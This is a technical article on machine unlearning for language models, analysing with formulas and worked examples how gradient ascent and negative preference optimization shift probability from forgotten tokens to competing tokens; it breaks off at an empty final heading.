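# Probability redistribution to competing tokens under gradient-ascent unlearning

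## Next-token probabilities and the losses used for unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had been trained without some of its data. For large language models, that data may be a private person's details, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, link much of the interest in unlearning to data-protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data.

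Training a new model without the unwanted material would work, but it requires a full training run. Most methods instead give the finished model a short extra round of training. Gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) do this to lower the probability of the unwanted text. Because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, lowering the probability of one word raises the probability of others. When asked about the unwanted text, the unlearned model may respond with a reworded version of it or with gibberish, depending on which words gained probability.

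### From hidden state to probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. To predict the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector for every position. The last layer's vector at the current position is the hidden state $h$ that matters here. The output head, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns it into scores. The row for token $i$ is that token's unembedding vector $w_i$, and the token's raw score, or logit, is the dot product

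$$z_i = w_i \cdot h.$$

(Some models add a constant for each token.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The ratio of token $i$'s probability to token $j$'s is $e^{z_i - z_j}$, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely.

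The running example is a question from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned language models on 200 fictitious author profiles written by GPT-4, each with 20 question-answer pairs. The question asks what genre of books Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Because Montenegro is fictitious, a model could have learned this only from the fine-tuning data.

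As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the model has written the answer as far as "in the genre of" and its vocabulary has only four tokens: "Historical" with a logit of 6, "Romance" with 3, "Mystery" with 2 and "the" with 0. Softmax gives "Historical" a probability of 0.934, "Romance" 0.047, "Mystery" 0.017 and "the" 0.002. If the goal is to forget the answer, "Historical" is the target token at this position, and the other three are competing tokens.

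The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $T$ for the length of the answer. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.35. If one of the ten drops to 0.01, the answer as a whole falls below 0.004, although nine tokens are as likely as before. A model can therefore make a sentence improbable by changing its mind, so to speak, at a single word.

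### The standard of success, and the benchmarks

The forget set contains the examples a developer wants removed, and the retain set contains those on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. An unlearned model is usually judged against a reference model trained from the same starting point on the retain set alone. Nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model this way, so TOFU uses a small fine-tuning set. Maini and colleagues set the task of removing 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors in that set and train the reference model directly. They then use a statistical test to compare how strongly the two models favour true answers over false ones. In Montenegro's case, a false answer keeps the sentence but replaces the genre with "Romance".

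A retrained model does not assign the forgotten answers a probability of zero. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score for exact memorization of the forget-set answers, with 5% of the TOFU authors to be forgotten. The original Llama-2-7B model scores 0.999, and the model that never saw those authors still scores 0.667, presumably because the question supplies the name and the phrasing, and ordinary grammar supplies most of the rest. A retrained model asked about Montenegro would be likely to get as far as "in the genre of" and then pick some genre. By this standard, the competing tokens should have the probabilities that an uninformed but fluent model would give them.

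Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, instead aim to erase the targeted knowledge as fully as possible, regardless of what a retrained model would do. They find that this goal and the goal of matching a retrained model usually lead to the same ranking of outcomes in practice.

Two other benchmarks recur in the measurements. KnowUnDo, from *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024), covers 30 books and 60 fictitious authors. It divides what a model knows about each one into a part to unlearn, such as an author's home address, and a part to keep, such as the author's genre. Montenegro's question would be in the part to keep. WMDP, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses four-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about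 25%, the rate of random guessing.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, by stepping the parameters down its gradient. GA takes the same loss on the forget set and steps up. Written as something to minimise, the GA loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

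where $\mathcal{D}_F$ is the forget set. The hope is that climbing the loss roughly reverses the descent that taught the model the answer.

Ren and colleagues trace the idea to unlearning for classifiers. The change of setting matters because a language model's lost probability can go to any other token in the vocabulary, while in a two-label classifier it can only go to the other label.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought GA to language models. They raised the loss of GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 200-token passages that the models had memorised. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. On nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, the larger models showed little or no damage and occasionally improved,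 but trying to forget many passages at once did substantial harm. The test for forgetting measured only whether the model reproduced the old text, not what it generated instead.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) argued most openly for GA in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to stop a model from giving harmful answers, needs good answers as well as bad ones, and people have to write the good ones. GA needs only the bad ones, which developers can collect from user reports or by deliberately trying to provoke the model. In their experiments, GA did better on alignment than reinforcement learning with 2% of the computing time. They acknowledged that negative examples alone gave them no information about what a desirable output would look like, so they accepted unrelated text or nonsensical strings as success.

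The GA loss also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a target token's probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues saw a sign of this when they tracked which parts of Llama-2-7B the GA updates affected. The effect through the output head stayed large late in the run, which they interpreted as the head rescaling its outputs to reduce the loss further. Neither the loss nor its gradient shows when the model resembles a retrained one, so a run that reaches that point continues past it.

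The common remedy is a second term that protects the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, which Maini and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, adds the ordinary training loss on retain examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

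with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second term. The alternative is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the current model's next-token distribution with the original model's at each position of the retain texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

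Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. This penalty applies to the whole vocabulary, including competing tokens, but only on retain prompts.

By 2026 hardly anyone proposes GA on its own. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) excludes it from a comparison of 14 methods as a degenerate case, after a run in which the model's general usefulness fell to 0.000 on TOFU's scale. According to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), researchers usually pair a forget loss with a retain term. The losses are still the usual baselines, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares GA, GradDiff and NPO on TOFU.

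### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed NPO because GA ruined models so quickly. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and rewards it for raising the first relative to the second. An unlearning request comes with a rejected answer and no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer from the formula and kept what was left:

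$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The NPO loss depends on the ratio of the forget answer's current probability to its probability under the original model. The positive number $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds to this ratio. At the start of unlearning the two models are identical, so the ratio is one and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$. The loss falls toward zero as the ratio does, so it has a lower bound, unlike the GA loss. An answer that has already become much less likely than under the original model also has less effect on the model's updates.

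The preferred answer that Zhang and colleagues removed was also the only part of DPO's loss that named a destination for the probability.

### What the losses leave open

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the competing tokens enter GA. For a target token $y$,

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The competing tokens' logits enter the loss only through the sum in the softmax denominator, so the target token's contribution to the loss depends only on its own probability. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the other 49,999 can divide the remaining probability in any way without changing that contribution. The same is true of NPO, whose loss is a function of the same answer probability and a constant from the frozen model.

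Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unlearners Can Lie* that a model can satisfy either loss by lowering the target's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. The four-token example shows how different the results of these two changes can be.

| Change to the logits | "Historical" | "Romance" | "Mystery" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.934 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| "Historical" falls from 6 to 1 | 0.087 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.032 |
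| "the" rises from 0 to 8.34 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.907 |

GA and NPO give the second and third rows the same score at this position, but a reader would not. In the second row, the model names a wrong but sensible genre, and the odds between "Romance" and "Mystery" are unchanged. In the third, it continues ungrammatically. This damage comes from raising only one competitor's logit. Raising the logits of "Romance", "Mystery" and "the" all by 5 would have produced exactly the second row's probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

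Real models show the same gap between the loss and the output. When Yao and colleagues applied GA to Meta's OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful examples passed 60 after about 200 batches, which corresponds to a probability of roughly $10^{-26}$. The model still produced harmful text in reply to harmful prompts at that point, but after about 1,000 batches it produced only blank space. Judged by the loss, forgetting was far along at both points.

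Zhai and colleagues raise the possibility that the lost probability moves to a close synonym and the distribution stays as peaked as it was, which worries people who want information removed. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the probability usually moves to rewordings of the forgotten answer, since the original model already assigned them high probability. *ReLearn* (2025) uses the term "probability seesaw effect" for the fall in the target's probability and the rise in its competitors'. With longer training, the probability may concentrate on a single word, which the model then repeats.

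A retain term affects the outcome only indirectly, through the parameters that forget prompts and retain prompts share, but this effect can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with NPO to forget 10% of the TOFU authors and raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2. To their surprise, this brought the model closer to the retrained one on the forget set as well. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence templates while NPO removes specific facts, so the model fills a familiar sentence with a wrong name. This result would be close to the second row of the table, although the combined loss does not require it.

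Gu and colleagues argue that both GA and NPO push a model towards extreme confidence in irrelevant tokens, partly because, they say, NPO's loss grows without bound as GA's does. The formulas don't support this argument, since the one they print for NPO goes to zero, and a loss that has the same value for two outcomes cannot explain why training reaches one of them. The explanation must come from which logits each update changes, and by how much, starting from the probabilities the model already has.

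## What one gradient-ascent step does to every logit

Suppose an update could change the logits at one position directly, without going through the model's weights. The GA loss at that position is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y).$$

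GA minimises this loss, so it moves each logit against its derivative. With a step size of $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v.$$

The target's logit falls, and every competing logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. This probability, $p_v$ for token $v$, is the token's share of the softmax denominator. The larger it is, the more a small rise in the token's logit increases the denominator and so lowers the target's probability. The competing probabilities sum to $1 - p_y$, so the competing logits together gain as much as the target's logit loses.

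In the Montenegro example, "Historical" starts with a probability of 0.934. A step with $\eta = 1$ lowers its logit by 0.066 and raises those of "Romance" by 0.047, "Mystery" by 0.017 and "the" by 0.002. "Romance" gets about 70% of the total increase and "the" less than 4%. The ungrammatical outcome, in which only the logit of "the" rises, would give the same loss, but this step does not move the logits in that direction.

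### A push that does not fade

A step lowers the target's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, so the decrease grows as the target becomes less likely. When "Historical" has a probability of 0.934, a step lowers its logit by $0.066\eta$. If its probability were 0.01, the decrease would be $0.99\eta$, 15 times as much. At the probability of $10^{-26}$ reached in Yao and colleagues' run on harmful text, each step would still lower the logit by almost exactly $\eta$. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a replacement for GA, treats it as a defect that GA makes weak corrections when the model assigns the forgotten token a high probability and strong ones when that probability is already low.

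Each step lowers the margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest competing logit. By the formulas above, the decrease is $\eta(1 - p_y + p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the leading competitor's probability. It approaches $2\eta$ as the target's probability nears 0 and the leading competitor's nears 1. In the GA run in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the margin kept falling without leveling off, and the loss on the retain examples exploded within tens of steps.

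The logarithm in the loss is responsible for this persistence. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the logit gradient for any training loss $f(p_y)$ that depends only on the target's probability:

$$\frac{\partial f(p_y)}{\partial z_i} = s(p_y)\,(p_i - \delta_i), \qquad s(p) = -f'(p)\,p,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. For the usual loss, $-\log p$, the factor $s$ equals 1 at every probability. GA reverses the sign and keeps the constant factor. If the loss were $-p$ instead, $s$ would equal $p$, and unlearning with its sign reversed would multiply every logit change by $p_y$. With the target at 0.01, its logit would then fall by 0.0099 instead of 0.99.

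*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning, works out the same derivative for the competing tokens. When a step lowers the target's probability rather than its log-probability, a competitor's logit rises in proportion to $p_y p_v$. This push therefore fades as $p_y$ falls, which would not happen with the log-probability. In both cases, the softmax divides the push among competitors in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely one gets the most.

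### From logits to probabilities

A token's probability can fall even when its logit rises, because softmax depends on how each logit moves relative to the others. The new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by its $e^{\Delta z}$ and then rescaled so that they sum to one. The table shows the results for two made-up distributions over five tokens, again with $\eta = 1$.

| | Target | A | B | C | D |
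|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely target:** before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| After | 0.454 | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| **Unlikely target:** before | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Change in logit | −0.99 | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| After | 0.002 | 0.804 | 0.139 | 0.043 | 0.012 |

With the likely target, all four competitors gain. The target loses 0.146, and A receives 77% of that.

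With the unlikely target, A's probability rises by 0.104, while the target's falls by only 0.008 from a starting value of 0.01. More than nine-tenths of A's gain therefore comes from B, C and D. Their logits also rose, but A's rose so much more that their probabilities fell. At this stage, a step meant to lower the target's probability mostly shifts probability among its competitors.

A simple rule separates the gainers from the losers. The step multiplies each competitor's probability by $e^{\eta p_v}$ and then divides by a total that is the same for all tokens. There is therefore a cutoff, and competitors with more probability than the cutoff gain while those with less lose. For small steps the cutoff is

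$$c = \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2 \;-\; p_y(1 - p_y).$$

In the likely-target case, $c$ is −0.17, so every competitor clears it. In the unlikely-target case it is 0.53, and only A does. (With a step as large as $\eta = 1$, the exact figure is 0.56.)

At the start of unlearning, the forget answer is usually the model's first choice. As long as the target is at least as likely as each competitor, every $p_v^2$ is at most $p_y p_v$, so the sum in the formula is at most $p_y(1 - p_y)$ and the cutoff is not above zero. Small GA steps therefore raise every competitor's probability until the target is no longer the most likely token.

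After that, the cutoff can turn positive. When the step is repeated from the likely-target distribution, B, C and D gain for the first two steps, after which the target has fallen to 0.267 and A has risen to 0.528. From the third step on, only A gains, and after five steps the target is at 0.004 and A at 0.936. The run moves from the first situation in the table to the second with no change in the loss or step size.

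### What is proved and what is only a trend

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect and proved part of it. They studied a classifier that applies a trainable linear layer and a softmax to a fixed feature vector $\phi$ of the input, much as a language model's output head is applied to its last hidden state. An ordinary gradient step on that layer's weights changes the logits by exactly the amounts above, with $\eta\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ in place of $\eta$.

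Treating the update as a direct step on the logits is accurate for a single prompt when only the output head trains. The effective step size scales with the squared norm of the hidden state, so doubling the norm makes the step four times as large. The proof does not cover the changes to hidden states in a full unlearning run, or the effect of its updates on other prompts through shared weights.

The proof looks at the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. In the notation used here, that ratio is

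$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j - \Delta z_i}}.$$

The sum is an average of exponentials, weighted by the current probabilities. Each exponential measures how far token $j$'s logit moved relative to token $i$'s. Token $i$ gains probability if the average is below one.

If $i$ is the target, its logit is the only one that falls, so the exponential is exactly one for the target and above one for every other token. The average is therefore above one, and the target's probability falls. If $i$ is the most likely competitor, no logit rises by more than its own, so no exponential exceeds one, and the target's is below one. The average is therefore below one, and the top competitor's probability rises. Both results hold for any starting distribution and any step size.

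Ren and Sutherland describe everything beyond these two results as a trend. Competitors with high probability tend to rise and those with low probability tend to fall. The concentration tends to be stronger when the starting distribution is more peaked or the target is less likely. The cutoff rule makes the first trend somewhat firmer than a trend, since a competitor never loses probability while a less likely one gains it, although the number of competitors that exceed the cutoff varies.

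Their summary lists it as guaranteed that the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into the top competitor, but the proof shows only that this competitor gains some probability. Their own analysis of a uniform distribution gives a counterexample. All the competitors tie and gain equally, so with 50 classes each would receive 1/49 of the target's loss.

Their simulations used 50 classes, five-dimensional features and a step size of 0.5. In the first test of a downward push, every class started with a probability of about 0.02, and pushing down class 42 spread its probability evenly over the other 49. They then chose weights that made the classifier fairly confident in classes 5 to 11 and pushed down class 11, the most likely class. Its probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the other classes hardly changed.

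The last 50-class test used the same weights but pushed down class 42, whose probability was only about $10^{-5}$. Class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which had gained when class 11 was the target. This is the unlikely-target case from the table on a larger scale.

The concentration was even clearer in a version with 1,000 classes. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the features may have had a larger norm in that run, which would have increased the effective step, so the difference cannot be attributed to the number of classes alone. They still expect the effect to matter even at small learning rates in language models, whose vocabularies usually exceed 50,000 tokens.

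Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduced these simulations with 50 and 1,000 classes. In their test with an already unlikely target, the distribution became so concentrated that the update changed it by at most about 3 in a million. When one class holds almost all the probability, the probabilities can barely change, but according to the formulas, each step still lowers the target's logit by nearly the full amount.

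### Evidence from preference training

The best-known measurements on language models come from studies of DPO. The part of DPO's gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability has the same form as a GA step, scaled by a weight that shrinks as the preferred answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small open models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, using 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of answers, including the preferred and rejected answers, rewordings of both, and answers to unrelated questions. With enough training, all of these became less likely, even the preferred answers, so the probability must have moved to answers they were not tracking.

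The model was fed the preferred answer one token at a time, and the probability of its top-ranked token was recorded at each position. The summed log-likelihood of these greedy tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised their log-likelihood from −130 to −90.

The rise fits the squeezing effect well, but it is weaker evidence than it may look because the measure tracks whichever token is most likely at each position, even if that token changes. The rise shows that the distributions became more peaked, which other kinds of sharpening could also produce. Tests of what makes the effect stronger or weaker provide better evidence. Fine-tuning on preferred answers for longer before DPO made the model's predictions more peaked, and the likelihood of other answers then fell faster during DPO, as the theory predicts.

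They also tried fine-tuning on the rejected answers first, so that DPO would not be pushing down answers that were already improbable. The greedy log-likelihood then dropped at the start of DPO, when the rejected answers were among the most probable, and ended lower than in the standard run. The log-likelihoods of the other answers fell more slowly.

Mouiche and Bahi found the same overall pattern in Pythia-410M. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4, but raised that of the greedy tokens by 5.9. The remedy of fine-tuning on rejected answers only partly worked for them. With it, the log-likelihood of unrelated answers fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6, but that of preferred answers fell by 12.2 instead of 11.9.

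They had more success with a gate that weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once its probability is low. With this gate, preferred answers gained 1.2 to 1.3, and unrelated answers lost only 1.4 to 3.9. This supports the idea that pushing on improbable targets causes much of the damage. The results don't measure how much, because the gate also keeps DPO's upward push on preferred answers strong for longer, as the researchers point out.

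Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, raise a more basic objection to using the squeezing effect to explain DPO. They prove that in the setting of the original proof, with fixed features and one-token answers, DPO never makes the preferred answer less likely, because the upward push on that answer counteracts the squeezing. They argue that if preferred answers do become less likely in real models, the explanation has to include how the hidden states change during training.

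The cancellation is easy to check. Pushing token $y^-$ down adds $\eta p_v$ to every other token's logit. Pushing $y^+$ up with the same strength at the same position subtracts $\eta p_v$ from every logit except its own. The two sets of changes combine to

$$\Delta z_{y^-} = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{y^+} = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_v = 0 \ \text{ for every other token.}$$

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts this for a single step but argues that squeezing still builds up over a whole answer. The preferred and rejected answers share a context only until they diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the pushes can cancel at the token after "I", but after that the contexts differ and nothing offsets the downward push on the rejected answer.

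Ren tested the accumulation with a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random features. He trained it on preferred and rejected sequences of equal length, drawing every token uniformly at random so that the data favoured no token. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the model's predictions. Adding the rejected sequences with an equal-sized push made the predictions noticeably more peaked.

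The dispute matters less for unlearning than for DPO, because GA has no preferred answer to offset the rise of the leading competitor, even at the first token. The DPO measurements are still indirect evidence, partly because rejected answers often start out improbable while forget answers start out likely. However, Li and colleagues also report squeezing in GA and NPO runs.

### Do competitors keep their ratios?

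Zhai and colleagues give a different account of where the probability goes under GA. They argue that GA mainly lowers the target's logit and leaves the gaps between competing logits unchanged, assuming that the change in the softmax denominator affects all competitors equally. The competitors would then keep their ratios to one another. Once the target $t$ had lost all its probability, a competitor $s$ would have

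$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}.$$

Deleting the target from the vocabulary and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives this same distribution. The result is correct if only the target's logit moves, as when "Historical" fell from 6 to 1 and the odds between "Romance" and "Mystery" stayed the same. But GA also moves the competitors' logits by different amounts, so the change in the shared denominator doesn't fully determine their new probabilities. The gap between two competitors' logits changes by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$, so the likelier one's lead grows at every step.

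The likely-target distribution allows a direct comparison between GA and the "ratios kept" rows, where the target has the same probability as under GA but the competitors share the rest in their original proportions.

| | Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| One step, GA | 0.454 | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| One step, ratios kept | 0.454 | 0.341 | 0.136 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
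| Five steps, GA | 0.004 | 0.936 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Five steps, ratios kept | 0.004 | 0.622 | 0.249 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

After one step the two predictions are fairly close, although the odds of A over B have grown from 2.5 to 2.9. After five steps the odds are about 21. GA then leaves B with less than a twentieth of the probability, whereas proportional sharing would leave it with a quarter.

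The proportional formula is a reasonable approximation when the target has nearly all the probability, because each competitor's logit then barely moves. In the Montenegro example, one step changes the odds between "Romance" and "Mystery" by only 3%. But each step shifts the odds toward the same token, and the shifts get larger as that token's probability grows.

The corrected arithmetic strengthens the warning by Zhai and colleagues about close synonyms when the synonym is the leading competitor, because it then ends up with more than its proportional share of the probability. The other alternatives fare worse. If a model originally gave several genres substantial probability, proportional sharing would preserve their relative probabilities, which might be close to how an uninformed model behaves. GA instead moves the model towards naming one genre every time.

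Proportional sharing is also harder to achieve than to set as a goal. *CE-U* sets the target's logit to minus infinity in a copy of the model's current logits, applies softmax, and trains the model towards the result, which gives each competitor probability $p_v/(1 - p_y)$. But a gradient step on this loss lowers the target's logit by $\eta p_y$ and raises each competitor's by $\eta p_v p_y/(1 - p_y)$. These are the GA changes multiplied by $p_y/(1 - p_y)$, so the step has the same direction as GA's and raises the leading competitor's logit most. Because the method recomputes its goal from the current logits, the goal also shifts towards that competitor. The step differs from GA's in size, since the multiplier is large while the model is confident in the target and approaches zero as the target's probability does.

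## How negative preference optimization changes the pace of redistribution

NPO multiplies GA's update by a number that shrinks as the forget answer becomes less likely. For a single answer, let $r$ be its current probability divided by its original one, so that the loss is $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$. Since $\log r$ changes exactly as much as $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ does, the chain rule gives

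$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

Everything to the right of $W$ is GA's gradient. A direct step on the logits at any position of the answer is therefore GA's step times $W$:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta W (1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta W p_v.$$

The leading competitor's logit still rises most. Both $r$ and $W$ start at 1, so the first NPO step is identical to a GA step. $W$ then falls towards zero along with $r$. For a single answer, this changes only the pace of redistribution. In a batch, answers that have lost less probability get more weight, so the combined update can point in a different direction from GA's.

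It helps to count the loss of probability in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. An answer that loses one nat becomes $e \approx 2.7$ times less likely. After a loss of $u$ nats,

$$W = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta u}},$$

which reaches one half at $u \approx 1.1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common default, that is 11 nats. With $\beta = 1$ it is just over one.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, that point moves to infinity and NPO becomes GA. Zhang and colleagues prove this for both the loss and its gradient. For small $\beta$, $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ is close to $\log 2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log r$, so the loss is close to $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$. The first term is constant, and the second is the GA loss minus another constant.

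### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much the weight slows a run in a much simpler model than a transformer, a two-class logistic regression trained by plain gradient descent. They assumed no more forget examples than parameters, and nearly orthogonal inputs, so that forgetting one example hardly affects the others. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under GA, but only like $\log t$ under NPO.

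The logit of a single forget example shows why. GA moves it by a roughly constant amount per step. Under NPO, once the logit has moved a distance $b$, the next step is proportional to $e^{-\beta b}$, and a quantity that slows down in this way follows

$$b(t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \frac{c\,\eta\, t}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of forget examples and $c$ is a constant. Doubling $\beta$ roughly halves the distance covered. The logarithm has no ceiling, however, so NPO keeps moving the model for as long as training lasts. The theorem also can't say anything about which competitors gain, because a two-class model has only one.

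Experiments on TOFU fit the theory. In the task of forgetting two authors, GA reached its best forget quality (the p-value of a test for differences from the retrained model) at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply, while NPO levelled off after several epochs. The KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on the forget set exploded under GA but settled at a moderate level under NPO. Because KL divergence covers the whole distribution and not just the target, this is fairly direct evidence that NPO's slower pace also limits the movement of the competing tokens.

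These runs used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has almost no effect on the steps. A weight that falls during the run does slow it, but how much depends on how long the earlier, larger gradients affect that average. The logarithmic law may therefore not hold exactly with AdamW.

### Fifty nats over forty tokens

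NPO's weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, and a long answer can become far less likely while the probability of each token changes only moderately. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and assumes that the drop in probability is spread equally across an answer's tokens.

| Nats lost by the answer | $W$ | Share of its original probability each token keeps, 40 tokens | The same, 5 tokens |
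|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 78% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 61% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 0.095 | 47% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 0.013 | 29% | 0.005% |

After a drop of 50 nats, NPO's updates are about a seventy-fifth the size of GA's. Spread evenly over 40 tokens, that drop is 1.25 nats per token, so a token that started at a probability of 0.95 would still be at about 0.27. Other tokens would then hold nearly three quarters of the probability at that position, but the target could still plausibly be sampled, and the run would have had little time to concentrate their share on one competitor.

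To see what happens to the competitors, suppose that all 40 positions start from the likely-target distribution used earlier, again with $\eta = 1$.

| | Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| GA, 5 steps | 0.004 | 0.936 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| NPO, 5 steps | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| NPO, 100 steps | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

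After five steps, NPO gives almost exactly the same probabilities as GA after two (0.27 for the target and 0.53 for A). Since $W$ scales every logit change in the answer equally, NPO follows nearly the same path as GA at a different speed. All the competitors gain probability early on that path, and if training ends there, the model mostly chooses among alternatives that were already plausible. If A to D were other genres, the unlearned model would usually name a wrong one. By step 100, A has pulled further ahead, so NPO delays the squeezing effect but does not remove it.

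Much depends on the assumption that the tokens share the loss equally. The push on a token is proportional to $1 - p_y$, so a token that the model predicts with near certainty hardly moves at first, while a less certain one falls quickly and is pushed harder as it falls. If five tokens of a 40-token answer account for the full 50 nats, each has lost 10 nats, and the last column of the first table applies to them. A loss that large is far into the region where one competitor takes nearly all the probability.

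### One weight for many tokens

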